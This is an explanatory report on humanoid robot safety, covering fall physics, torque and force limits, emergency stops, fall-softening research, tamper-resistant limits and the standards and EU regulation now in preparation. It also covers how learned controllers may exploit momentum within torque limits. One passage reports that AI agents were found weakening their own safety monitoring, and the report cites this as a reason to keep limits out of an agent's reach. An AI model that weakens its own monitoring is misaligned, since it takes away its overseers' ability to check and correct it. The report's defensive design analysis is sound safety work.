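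*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineering association IEEE, puts the average humanoid at 66 kg. A 70 kg robot presses on the floor with 70 × 9.81 ≈ 687 N, and at each step all of that force goes through one foot. ISO/TS 15066 allows at most 220 N of sustained contact anywhere on the body, and that limit is for the thigh and knee. If the robot steps on the hand of someone kneeling beside it, the force can reach nearly five times the 140 N limit for the hand without any fault in the motors or the controller.

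The legs also need strong joints. If the robot stands on one bent leg with the knee 0.2 metres in front of the vertical line along which its 687 N weight acts, the knee has to supply 687 × 0.2 ≈ 137 N·m. When the leg is in the air, the same torque can push a foot 0.4 metres from the knee against a person or object with about 340 N, so a fixed torque limit that lets the robot stand this way also allows a push of that force.

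Standing upright takes much less torque, about 14 N·m if the knee is only 2 centimetres off the line. A robot could therefore stand still on nearly straight legs within a low torque limit, but it couldn't climb stairs, squat to pick up a box or recover from a hard push.

A fall that lowers the 70 kg robot's centre of mass by 0.8 metres releases 70 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 550 joules. Under the standard's collision model, a person's chest may absorb 1.6 joules, about 350 times less. Most of the energy would go into the floor and the robot, but even 1% of it would be more than three times the chest limit.

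### Why catching a stumble takes peak torque

When someone pushes the robot forward, its ankles can press the toes down. This moves the centre of pressure, the point where the floor's upward force effectively acts, ahead of the ankle by a distance

p = τ / mg

where τ is the combined torque of both ankles and m the robot's mass. The body behaves like an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is a distance x ahead of the ankle and at height h, its forward acceleration is

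ẍ = (g/h)(x − p)

The robot tips faster and faster if x is greater than p, and slows down if x is smaller. At forward speed v, it can come to rest without taking a step only if

x + v√(h/g) ≤ p

The left-hand side is the capture point, where the robot would have to put its foot to come to a stop. Prather and Keller list it among the measures that a stability standard could build on.

If the robot is upright when the push comes, x is zero, and the fastest speed the ankles can absorb is

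v = (τ/mg)√(g/h)

With h at 0.9 metres and an ankle torque of 80 N·m, the limit is 0.38 m/s, the speed produced by a 270 N push lasting a tenth of a second. At 40 N·m, a 135 N push of the same duration is enough to topple the robot unless it steps or uses its arms. More ankle torque would not help much, because at about 80 N·m the centre of pressure is already 12 centimetres ahead of the ankle, close to the end of a typical foot.

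A harder push forces the robot to step, and the less time it has, the more torque the step takes. A simple model treats the leg as a 10 kg rod, 0.8 metres long, that the hip swings through 40 degrees, speeding up for the first half and braking for the second. Ignoring gravity, an ordinary half-second step takes about 24 N·m. A quarter-second step takes four times as much, about 95 N·m.

With the hip capped at 40 N·m, the fast step would take 0.39 seconds instead of 0.25. During the step, the capture point accelerates away from the supporting foot. If it starts 15 centimetres ahead of the centre of pressure, it is 34 centimetres ahead after 0.25 seconds and 54 centimetres ahead after 0.39. The capped robot therefore has to take a longer step, which is harder to support.

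The knee then has to stop the body from sinking. If the robot is dropping at 0.5 m/s when its foot lands and the leg stops it in a tenth of a second, the leg carries 350 N on top of the robot's weight. With the knee 0.2 metres off the line of force, it must supply about 207 N·m of torque. A 150 N·m limit, meant to prevent a 375 N push, is enough to hold the robot on one bent leg, but during this landing the knee would buckle and the robot would fall with 550 joules of energy.

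Makers build in spare torque for such moments. Unitree's specifications list a maximum knee torque of 90 to 120 N·m for the 35 kg G1, depending on the version, and about 360 N·m for the larger H1. The H1 weighs about 47 kg, so standing on one leg with its knee 0.2 metres from the vertical line through its centre of mass would take only about 92 N·m.

Allowing high torque only in short bursts would not prevent kicks, because kicks are also short. A recovery step would kick anyone whose shin was in the way. Halfway through the quarter-second step in the example, the foot is moving at about 4.5 m/s and the leg has 33 joules of kinetic energy.

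A robot can have little margin for recovery even at full strength. *RecoverFormer* (2026) tested a learned recovery policy on a simulated G1 by pushing its torso for a tenth of a second from eight directions. The robot recovered from every push of up to 100 N and from a little over two-thirds of those at 250 to 300 N. A 70 kg person who walks into a G1 at 1 m/s without bouncing off delivers about as much momentum as a 230 N push of the same duration.

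A maker could repeat such pushes with lower and lower torque limits to find out how much torque a robot can spare. This would be a better guide than the ankle formula, which leaves out stepping and arm movements.

### What a stop does to a walking robot

Cutting the power usually makes a collaborative arm safe because brakes clamp its joints and hold it in place, but a walking robot can't stay upright without power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* defines the three stop categories for the company's arms, and the table applies them to both kinds of robot.

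| Stop category | Bolted-down arm | Walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0: cuts power at once | Brakes hold it; without brakes, it coasts and may sink | Crumples if its joints go slack, or may topple in one piece if brakes lock them |
| 1: halts under power, then cuts it | Comes to a controlled stop, and the brakes then hold it | Can stop walking and sit down first, but may fall if it is still standing when the power goes |
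| 2: halts and keeps power on | Holds its position | Stays up while its balance controller works, making small corrections all the time |

Prather and Keller write that a humanoid with every joint braked and unpowered is not necessarily safe, because engineers have to assume that a locked pose is unstable. Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, argues in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* that cutting power to a walking humanoid may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. FORT sells safety systems for mobile robots, so it has an interest in the argument, but the physics supports it. Cutting power immediately still makes sense when a robot is hanging in a harness or already lying on the floor.

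Four-legged robots have the same difficulty in a milder form. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services*, the programmers' documentation for its robot Spot, warns that suddenly switching off the motors makes the robot drop, and recommends letting it settle first. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users of its RBQ robot to allow up to about a metre for a safety stop on flat ground, and more on slopes. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* reports that Melonee Wise, then at Agility Robotics, complained in 2025 that the humanoid industry lacked even a basic red button that brings the robot to a stop. Agility has since described a category 1 stop for its robot Digit.

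A controlled stop takes time, which someone with a trapped hand may not have. It also needs a working balance controller, and if that controller is the learned policy that has just malfunctioned, the stop depends on the part it was meant to guard against. A separate, simpler balance controller could take over, as in the Simplex architecture, but only if it can still recover the robot's balance.

Most safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazards, but Prather and Keller point out that a moving humanoid may have to recoil or shift parts of its body to stop in a stable pose. The robot could hit someone with these movements even if they prevent a fall.

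### Making the fall softer

If a fall is unavoidable, the robot can try to land gently. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* describes a commercial system in which the motor drives damp the joints instead of cutting torque. Each motor resists movement, so the robot sinks more slowly and the joints convert some of its energy into heat. Damping absorbs energy only where a joint is turning, so a robot that tips over about the edge of its feet without bending its joints keeps most of its energy until it lands.

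*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained two neural networks to manage a Unitree G1's falls. One small network monitors the robot's tilt and joint movements for signs that it can no longer recover. When it detects them, the second network takes over and controls how the robot lands. The team compared this system with three alternatives in more than 5,000 simulated falls, some starting at speeds of up to 4 m/s.

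| Behaviour during the fall | Average peak contact force (N) | Falls in which the head or hands were hit |
|---|---|---|
| Walking controller carries on | 4,036 | 99% |
| Robot holds an upright pose | 3,132 | 82% |
| Joints damp the movement | 3,138 | 56% |
| SafeFall | 1,279 | 0.7% |

SafeFall reduced the average peak force by 68%. Damping, the option closest to a non-learned backstop, reduced it by 22%, no more than holding a fixed pose did. The gain was smaller in tests on a real G1, where peak impulse (force multiplied by time) was 22% lower with SafeFall than with damping.

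These results measure damage to the robot, not injury to people. Meng and colleagues weighted each body part by how costly it is to replace and how much the robot depends on it. In training, a blow to the head or hands counted 2,000 times as much as the same blow to the torso, thighs or elbows. The robot therefore learned to land on its sturdy parts, which may be the parts most likely to injure someone underneath. The robot has no input that shows where people are, and the method works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground.

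The average force of 1,279 N is also still more than four times the 280 N allowed for a brief blow to the chest, though the peak would be different on a person's body, which is softer than the floor. The system gives about 0.4 seconds' warning, in which a person already walking away would cover only about 65 centimetres.

The predictor also raised false alarms, misclassifying 0.06% of stable states as falls. At 50 predictions a second, the same rate in normal work would produce about 108 false alarms an hour. The rate in normal work is probably much lower, because those states came from deliberately disturbed walking and there were no false alarms when the team pushed the real robot. A safety function would still need evidence from long periods of normal work, since every false alarm could make a stable robot fall.

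Covers protect the robot whichever way it falls. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, covered a 42 kg humanoid with a material that is soft in slow contact but stiffens within a millisecond when struck. When they dropped a 5 kg weight from one metre onto a 12-millimetre sample, the material cut the peak force by 87%. The robot survived more than thirty hard falls with the covers, but broke after one or two without them.

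Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to protect the robot, but they also measured the pressure on what it hit. The covers reduced the peak pressure on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals (MPa) when someone pushed the robot over, and from 19.4 to 8.0 MPa when its arm struck a punchbag. The lower punchbag figure equals 800 N/cm², more than three times the 240 N/cm² that the standard would allow for a brief blow to the chest. The comparison is rough because the team tested a punchbag, not a person or a crash-test dummy. Covers also don't reduce the robot's weight on anyone it pins to the ground.

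### How often do humanoids fall on people?

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) sorts 126 events involving humanoids into twelve types of accident. The most common type was a fall onto a person, with 18 cases (14%), followed by a blow from an arm or torso, with 15 (12%). A swinging leg accounted for 10 (8%).

Wen took the 126 events from 48 research papers, 15 public reports of industrial demonstrations and 63 online videos, not from injury records. Wen and a hired annotator labelled the events and agreed closely, which suggests that the categories are clear but not that the sample is representative. People are more likely to post a video of a fall than of a pinched finger, and nobody knows how many hours the robots ran without incident. The study therefore can't show how often humanoids fall on people or how badly those people are hurt.

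It is more useful as a list of hazards. Falls, arm or torso blows and leg swings make up 43 of the 126 events, about a third, so limits on the hands alone would miss much of the problem. Wen also found that 73% of the events involved at least two warning signs within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, such as a slipping foot followed by a sudden twist of the torso. One warning sign on Wen's list is torque saturation, when a joint reaches the most torque it can deliver, and a tighter torque limit would make this happen more often.

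### Gentle arms and strong legs

A designer could hold a humanoid's arms to the force limits for collaborative robots and leave its legs strong. The robot does most of its intended touching with its hands, and its arms can be much weaker than its legs because they don't have to support the body. A safety controller could also stop the arms and legs separately. If the robot trapped someone's hand, the controller could cut the torque in the arms immediately while the legs stayed powered and sat the robot down.

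This would protect people from many ordinary hazards, such as a hand that presses too hard while passing someone a cup. It is probably the most practical use of hardware force limits on a walking robot, but the limbs are not independent of each other.

Swinging the arms helps the robot balance. Suppose a push sets the 70 kg robot moving forward at 0.4 m/s, which gives its body about 25 kg·m²/s of angular momentum about the ankles. Two 4 kg arms, each 0.7 metres long, can take up about a quarter of that if they swing at 5 radians per second, but this moves the hands at 3.5 m/s. If a safety limit holds the hands to 0.78 m/s, the permitted speed from the earlier chest example, the arms can take up only about 6%, so the robot has to step sooner or more often.

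The robot may also need to catch itself with its arms. *Bracing for Impact* (2025) studies a humanoid that recovers from a push by bracing its arms against its surroundings, and notes that a robot typically has less than half a second to recover. Suppose the 70 kg robot is tipping towards a wall at 0.5 m/s, with its centre of mass 0.3 metres in front of its feet. To stop it within 0.2 seconds, a hand 1.3 metres above the floor has to push with about 280 N, twice the sustained limit for the chest. A bent arm limited to 140 N would fold, and the robot would hit the wall or anyone standing there.

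The legs can still kick. An engineer could allow high torque only in a leg whose foot is on the ground, which would weaken a kick during normal walking. But the fast recovery step in the earlier example needs 95 N·m from a leg in the air, so the safety controller would have to raise the limit when the robot is moving most violently. A foot sensor also can't distinguish the floor from someone's toes, so the controller could allow high torque in a leg that is pressing on a person.

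Weak arms don't limit the force of the torso either. The robot can lean its weight on someone, and if it walks into them, its whole mass may contribute to the impact. The standard's collision model limits a rigid 70 kg body to 0.35 m/s when it hits the chest of someone free to recoil, and to about 0.11 m/s if the person is against a wall.

China's first national humanoid standards, which take effect on 1 April 2027, recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). By the same model, a collision at 0.5 m/s puts about 3.2 joules into the chest, twice the permitted energy. A real robot's joints would give way a little, so the actual energy is probably lower. The recommended speed is a sensible step, but it does not make it acceptable for a robot to walk into someone.

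The existing limits may not be right even for the arms. Prather and Keller call it "completely unknown" how limits based on the onset of pain would apply to a humanoid, because the methods for setting and checking them assume a single arm. They also warn against applying the limits to chance contact with bystanders. The limits are meant for planned collaboration, where someone has assessed the task and its risks.

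### Standards for robots that can fall

Prather and Keller identify stability as the main barrier to using humanoids around people. Most robot safety standards are written for robots with a base that is bolted down or stays upright without balancing. The one exception they found, the American standard R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots, doesn't exclude legged robots, but the only tipping risk it covers is from a load that is too heavy or too far out.

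They also doubt that performance levels are enough for balance. These levels are based on failures per hour, which suits worn-out relays and broken sensors, but a humanoid can slip on a wet floor with every component working. The report therefore recommends measuring how often the robot succeeds at specific tasks, such as standing while someone pushes it, walking with a load or falling into a safe position. It draws on ISO 21448, a car industry standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction.

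Such tests can't cover every combination of task, floor and disturbance, and the report acknowledges that nobody has proved that a robot that passes them will do equally well at work. It describes a cautious alternative for now, as an illustration rather than a proposed rule. When a person comes within a distance equal to the robot's height, adjusted for its speed, the robot plants both feet and stays almost still, in a pose from which it would fall away from the person.

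ISO is preparing an international standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. It lists the standard as a committee draft that national experts are reviewing. Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would mean publication around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

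The draft covers robots that move on legs, wheels or by any other means, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A second part will cover integrating the robots into particular applications. According to Counterpoint Research, less than a fifth of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and warehousing, so most current uses may fall outside the standard. For robots in other settings, ISO points to standards such as ISO 13482, on personal care robots. Prather and Keller note that ISO 13482 refers to stability tests for wheelchairs, which don't cover a machine that balances itself.

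## Can the limit be kept out of the learned controller's reach, and proved to work?

A force limit is a safeguard independent of the learned policy only if the policy cannot raise it. A typical policy cannot do so directly, because it outputs only joint targets, not safety settings. The more likely threats are the people and programs around the policy, such as a careless technician, a faulty update or a task planner running on the same computer.

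### Who can raise the limit, and who would notice

| Where the limit is | Who or what can raise it | What would reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| Clutch set by hand | A technician with a tool; wear, heat or dirt can also shift it | A broken seal or a displaced paint mark; for wear, only a slip test |
| Drive limit locked in hardware | Someone who rewires or replaces the drive | A serial-number check and a force test after each repair |
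| Limit in rewritable firmware | Anyone with the configuration password, the maker through an update, or an intruder | A changed checksum or version number, if a separate device checks it |
| Limit in the policy's own software | The developer by retraining, or any program with write access to the main computer | Often nothing, until someone measures the force |

No command from a computer can turn a clutch's adjusting nut. A humanoid does have hands, so the nut belongs under a locked cover.

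An electronic limit can be almost as secure if the maker fixes it in a circuit, for example one that switches the motor off when the signal from the current sensor exceeds a reference voltage set by a resistor. Raising that limit requires resoldering the circuit or replacing the drive. A repair shop could still accidentally raise it by fitting a drive from a stronger robot model.

Firmware is easier to change, and the force it allows depends on the calibration data as well as the current limit. The drive calculates the current by multiplying the sensor's voltage by a stored scale factor. In the earlier example, 10 amperes produced 50 N·m at the shoulder. If someone halves the scale factor, the drive reads 20 amperes as 10, and the joint can exert 100 N·m while the configuration screen still shows a limit of 10 amperes. A checksum, a short code calculated from the stored settings, therefore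 has to cover the calibration data as well as the limit.

A maker can also require every update to carry a digital signature made with a key that is not stored on the robot, so programs on the robot cannot produce a valid update. Signatures do not protect against the maker's own mistakes, and a correctly signed update with the wrong limit could reach a whole fleet overnight.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machinery, will require some of these precautions from 20 January 2027. Machines will have to collect evidence of any change to their software or configuration, legitimate or not, and keep a log of safety-software versions for five years. A log helps investigators after an accident. The safety controller should also refuse to power the motors when the checksum is wrong, to prevent accidents.

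Researchers have paid less attention to tampering than to collisions. Sárosi's review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity. People inside a company can also weaken a safeguard, and the disputed lawsuit against Figure AI alleges that this happened there.

In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had found some of its AI agents weakening their own safety monitoring. The finding has little bearing on a network that only outputs joint targets, but it matters more for a robot that takes its tasks from an agent able to run programs on the main computer. That agent may have access to any force limit stored there, but it would not have access to a clutch or a hardware-locked drive.

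### When the planner chooses the limit

Locking the limits is not enough if the robot has several and a learned planner chooses the task, because the planner then in effect chooses the limit. Suppose the safety controller allows 25 N·m at the shoulder for handing things to people and 100 N·m for lifting crates. With the hand half a metre from the shoulder, those limits let it press with 50 N and 200 N respectively. A planner that mistakes a person in a brown coat for a cardboard box could select the crate setting. The hand could then press on the person's chest with 200 N, above the 140 N limit for sustained contact there, even with every certified part working correctly.

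Even rare errors of this kind matter. If the robot changes task 20 times an hour and the planner selects too high a limit once in 10,000 changes, the wrong limit applies about once every 500 hours. Performance level d (PL d) allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Many of the planner's errors would happen with nobody nearby, but its error rate is 2,000 times the maximum for a PL d safety function.

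Some planners go further and set the force limit themselves. Zhang and colleagues describe turning instructions in ordinary language, such as a rule not to exceed 5 N on a cable, into limits for the safety layer. They also warn that current models still misinterpret force and tolerance limits when contact is complicated.

A commercial system already lets learned perception relax a safeguard. One example of NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics, a package of safety hardware and software, is an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's own sensors tend to misclassify cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, which makes it move very slowly. To address this, cameras around the loading area feed a neural network that tracks people and vehicles. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the network detects no workers in the loading area, Halos temporarily mutes the forklift's onboard safety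 system, then switches it back on when a worker enters the area.

A simple rule-based program on an isolated processor decides whether to mute the sensors, but it relies on the network's detections. If the network misses a worker, the program will still mute the sensors. NVIDIA adds a monitor that restores the onboard safety system when a camera fails, steam blocks the view or the images differ too much from the training data. But the network could still miss someone in a clear image.

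One remedy is a force ceiling that no mode can exceed, built into a clutch or a hardware-locked drive. It protects people if the planner requests a limit that is far too high. But like any fixed limit, it must be high enough for the heaviest task, so the hand in the example could still press with 200 N.

In a stricter design, the planner can lower an arm's limit at any time, but only the safety controller can raise it, after checking its own sensors. Before allowing the crate setting, the controller might check that the robot is in a marked loading zone and that a conventional laser scanner detects nothing nearby except the shelf. If these checks wrongly passed once in 1,000 times, independently of the planner's errors, the wrong limit would apply once in 500,000 hours instead of once in 500. That is still twice the rate PL d allows. The higher limit should also expire after a few seconds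 unless the sensors keep confirming that these conditions hold.

A force sensor in the wrist isn't enough to confirm a heavy load, because 50 N of resistance could come from a 5 kg box or from someone's trapped arm. Sensors that cover more of the body may help. Robotics & Automation News reports that Generative Bionics is combining independent safety-critical control with a skin that detects force, pressure and proximity. The company plans its first tests in a working shipyard in early 2027.

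People nearby also need to know which mode the robot is in. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that ambiguous modes can lead people to stand too close or put their hands in the wrong place. A coloured light would help, provided the safety controller operates it rather than the planner.

The European Union's rules partly address the problem. They prohibit changes to a safety function's settings, whether by the machine or its operators, where these could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. Machines with several modes that need different protection must have a selector that locks in each position, or another method that restricts certain functions to certain operators. That requirement suits a machine whose supervisor turns a key at the start of a shift, but it is less clear how the rules apply to a robot that switches between approved limits every few minutes.

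### Harm within the limit

An arm can build up dangerous energy without exceeding its torque limit, as in the earlier example of the 84-joule swing. Policies trained under torque limits can learn to use momentum this way. In a standard reinforcement learning exercise, a motor has to raise a pendulum it is too weak to lift directly. Successful policies swing the pendulum back and forth until it has enough energy to reach the top.

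The same trick would work for a robot's arm. The 4 kg arm in the earlier examples needs 13.7 N·m to stay horizontal. If the shoulder is limited to 10 N·m and the arm rises slowly, it gets stuck 47 degrees from hanging straight down. But if the shoulder applies the full 10 N·m from the start, it does 15.7 joules of work over a quarter turn. Raising the arm to horizontal takes only 13.7 joules, so the arm swings past horizontal. As it passes 47 degrees, it has 3.8 joules of kinetic energy, more than twice the absorbed-energy limit for a chest in the standard's collision model.

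A tighter torque limit could therefore lead a policy to swing the robot's arms, unless a speed limit or the training prevents it. But the pendulum is a toy problem, and it is unclear how often humanoid policies learn to do this.

Other injuries depend on what the robot is handling or where the person is standing:

- **Leverage:** A robot closes a door by pushing with 50 N, 0.8 metres from the hinges. A finger caught 2 centimetres from the hinges bears about 2,000 N.
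- **Weight:** A 5 kg box that slips from the robot's hands at a height of one metre lands with 49 joules, with no help from the motors.
- **Heat:** A full kettle takes only about 20 N to lift, and the robot can pour boiling water on someone with hardly any force.
- **Stairs:** A 100 N push lasting 0.3 seconds sets a 70 kg person moving at 0.43 m/s. By the balance model in the previous section, this is just enough to force the person to take a step, which is usually harmless on a flat floor but not at the top of a staircase.

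The sharp tools discussed earlier belong in the same group. No practical torque limit can prevent all of these injuries, so the maker or operator also has to restrict where the robot goes and what it handles. The European Union will similarly require the control systems of machines with "self-evolving" behaviour to keep those machines within a defined task and movement space. A conventional program can enforce a no-go zone around a staircase if the robot knows its position reliably.

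### Testing a torque limit and testing a person detector

An engineer can test a torque limit against its worst case by fixing the robot's hand to a force gauge, commanding the highest torque the software accepts and reading the force. Any policy's commands have to pass through the same limit. The engineer then disables one sensor channel at a time and checks that the arm stops. For a clutch, the engineer only needs to turn the joint with a torque wrench until the clutch slips.

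The tester still has to repeat the measurements at different temperatures and after wear, and estimate the electronics' failure rate from component data. But retraining the policy does not invalidate the results, as long as nobody changes the limit or the hardware.

A learned person detector has no single worst case to test. It might find everyone who stands upright in good light but miss someone kneeling behind a pallet, and nobody can list all such situations in advance. Suppose a robot meets people ten times an hour and every miss counts as a dangerous failure. To meet PL d, the detector must miss fewer than one person in ten million. A detector that finds 99.9% of people would miss someone every 100 hours on average, which is 10,000 times too often.

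Proving the required rate at 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 30 million encounters without a miss, or three million hours of operation at ten encounters an hour. Strictly, the count would have to restart whenever the developer retrained the detector. Individual video frames do not count as separate tests, because a detector that misses someone in one frame will probably miss them in the next.

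As with balance, PL d is an awkward measure for a neural network because the network can fail while every component works. ISO 13849 deals with design errors mainly through rules on how engineers write and check software, but engineers can't review a network's logic line by line. Hsu (2026), in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap*, criticizes existing robot safety frameworks more broadly for assuming deterministic machines in controlled environments. That assumption is a serious problem for a learned detector, but much less so for a torque limit, which remains predictable even when the policy isn't.

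A conventional safety scanner can keep a robot at a distance from people without a learned detector, because it only measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, and it can meet PL d. But it can't distinguish a pillar from a person, and a robot that stops for every pillar gets little work done. Agility Robotics is therefore adding learned person detection to Digit 5, which puts a neural network inside the safeguard. A fixed force limit, by contrast, works without identifying what the robot has touched.

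### A specification for AI in safety functions

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The proposal, BSI's *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, explains that existing functional-safety standards don't fully cover AI, which makes it hard for industries to use AI in safety-critical systems.

The first part of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* will set requirements for using AI within a safety function, for using a non-AI safety function to make an AI system safe, and for using AI to design or verify safety functions, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. A torque limit around a learned policy is a non-AI safety function, whereas Digit 5's person detector uses AI within a safety function. The specification is still in preparation. The comment period on a draft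 of its third part, a set of examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to its project listing.

Agility Robotics is contributing to the specification. It wants developers to measure an AI model's safety performance, identify the causes of its failures and manage the remaining risk. It also wants them to monitor deployed robots for unexpected conditions and gradual changes in performance. Monitoring is sensible because tests before sale can't cover everything, but it may reveal a problem only after the robot has failed to detect someone.

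NVIDIA's Halos addresses part of the problem with a safety processor in its computing module that is physically isolated from the main computer and has its own power, clocks and connections. NVIDIA describes the processor as capable of SIL 3, the second-highest grade in the functional-safety standard IEC 61508. That grade does not cover the accuracy of a neural network that supplies the processor with information. A torque limit running on the same processor would avoid this weakness if its sensors and its means of cutting torque were also certified.

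NVIDIA also runs an accredited inspection lab, which checks whether a customer has integrated Halos correctly and met the requirements for AI safety and cybersecurity. Agility is using the lab for Digit. The customer takes the lab's certificate to an outside body, such as TÜV Rheinland, for final certification. This can save work because the customer doesn't have to prove the safety of the whole platform again. But NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the products its lab inspects, so the outside body's judgement matters more. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept for the trailer-loading example, which is useful but doesn't certify a finished system.

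### European law from January 2027

The European Union's machinery regulation treats some learned safeguards more strictly than conventional ones. An outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Outside assessment is not always compulsory for conventional person detectors or the logic units that run safety functions. A maker that relies on a conventional torque limit may therefore have an easier route to market than one that relies on a learned detector.

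The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the term could cover only systems that keep learning after deployment, or also those whose training ends before sale. Most deployed AI systems are of the second kind. The regulation's instructions on risk assessment refer to an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, which favours the narrower reading. On that reading, a person detector could avoid compulsory assessment because its network no longer changes, although it would be just as hard to test.

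The regulation does not cover machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories, specific equipment for fairgrounds and amusement parks, or certain household appliances, so some of the humanoids now in laboratories and theme parks may fall outside it.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, applies to machinery. Machines had been due to follow both the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that legislators wanted to avoid overlap. The European Commission must now write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that the machinery regulation will be the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.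 Unless the Commission acts early, the machinery regulation will apply for about 18 months before these detailed AI requirements do.

The European Union also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system now performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so automating a task is not enough. A learned controller that only moves boxes would probably not count as a safety component if a separate force limit protected people, which gives makers a legal reason to keep the limit outside the controller.

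The distinction is harder to apply to balance. If a robot's safe stop relies on a learned controller to sit the robot down so that it doesn't fall on anyone, that controller is arguably performing a safety function. The maker would then have to prove that the controller works, even if every torque limit on the robot were purely mechanical.
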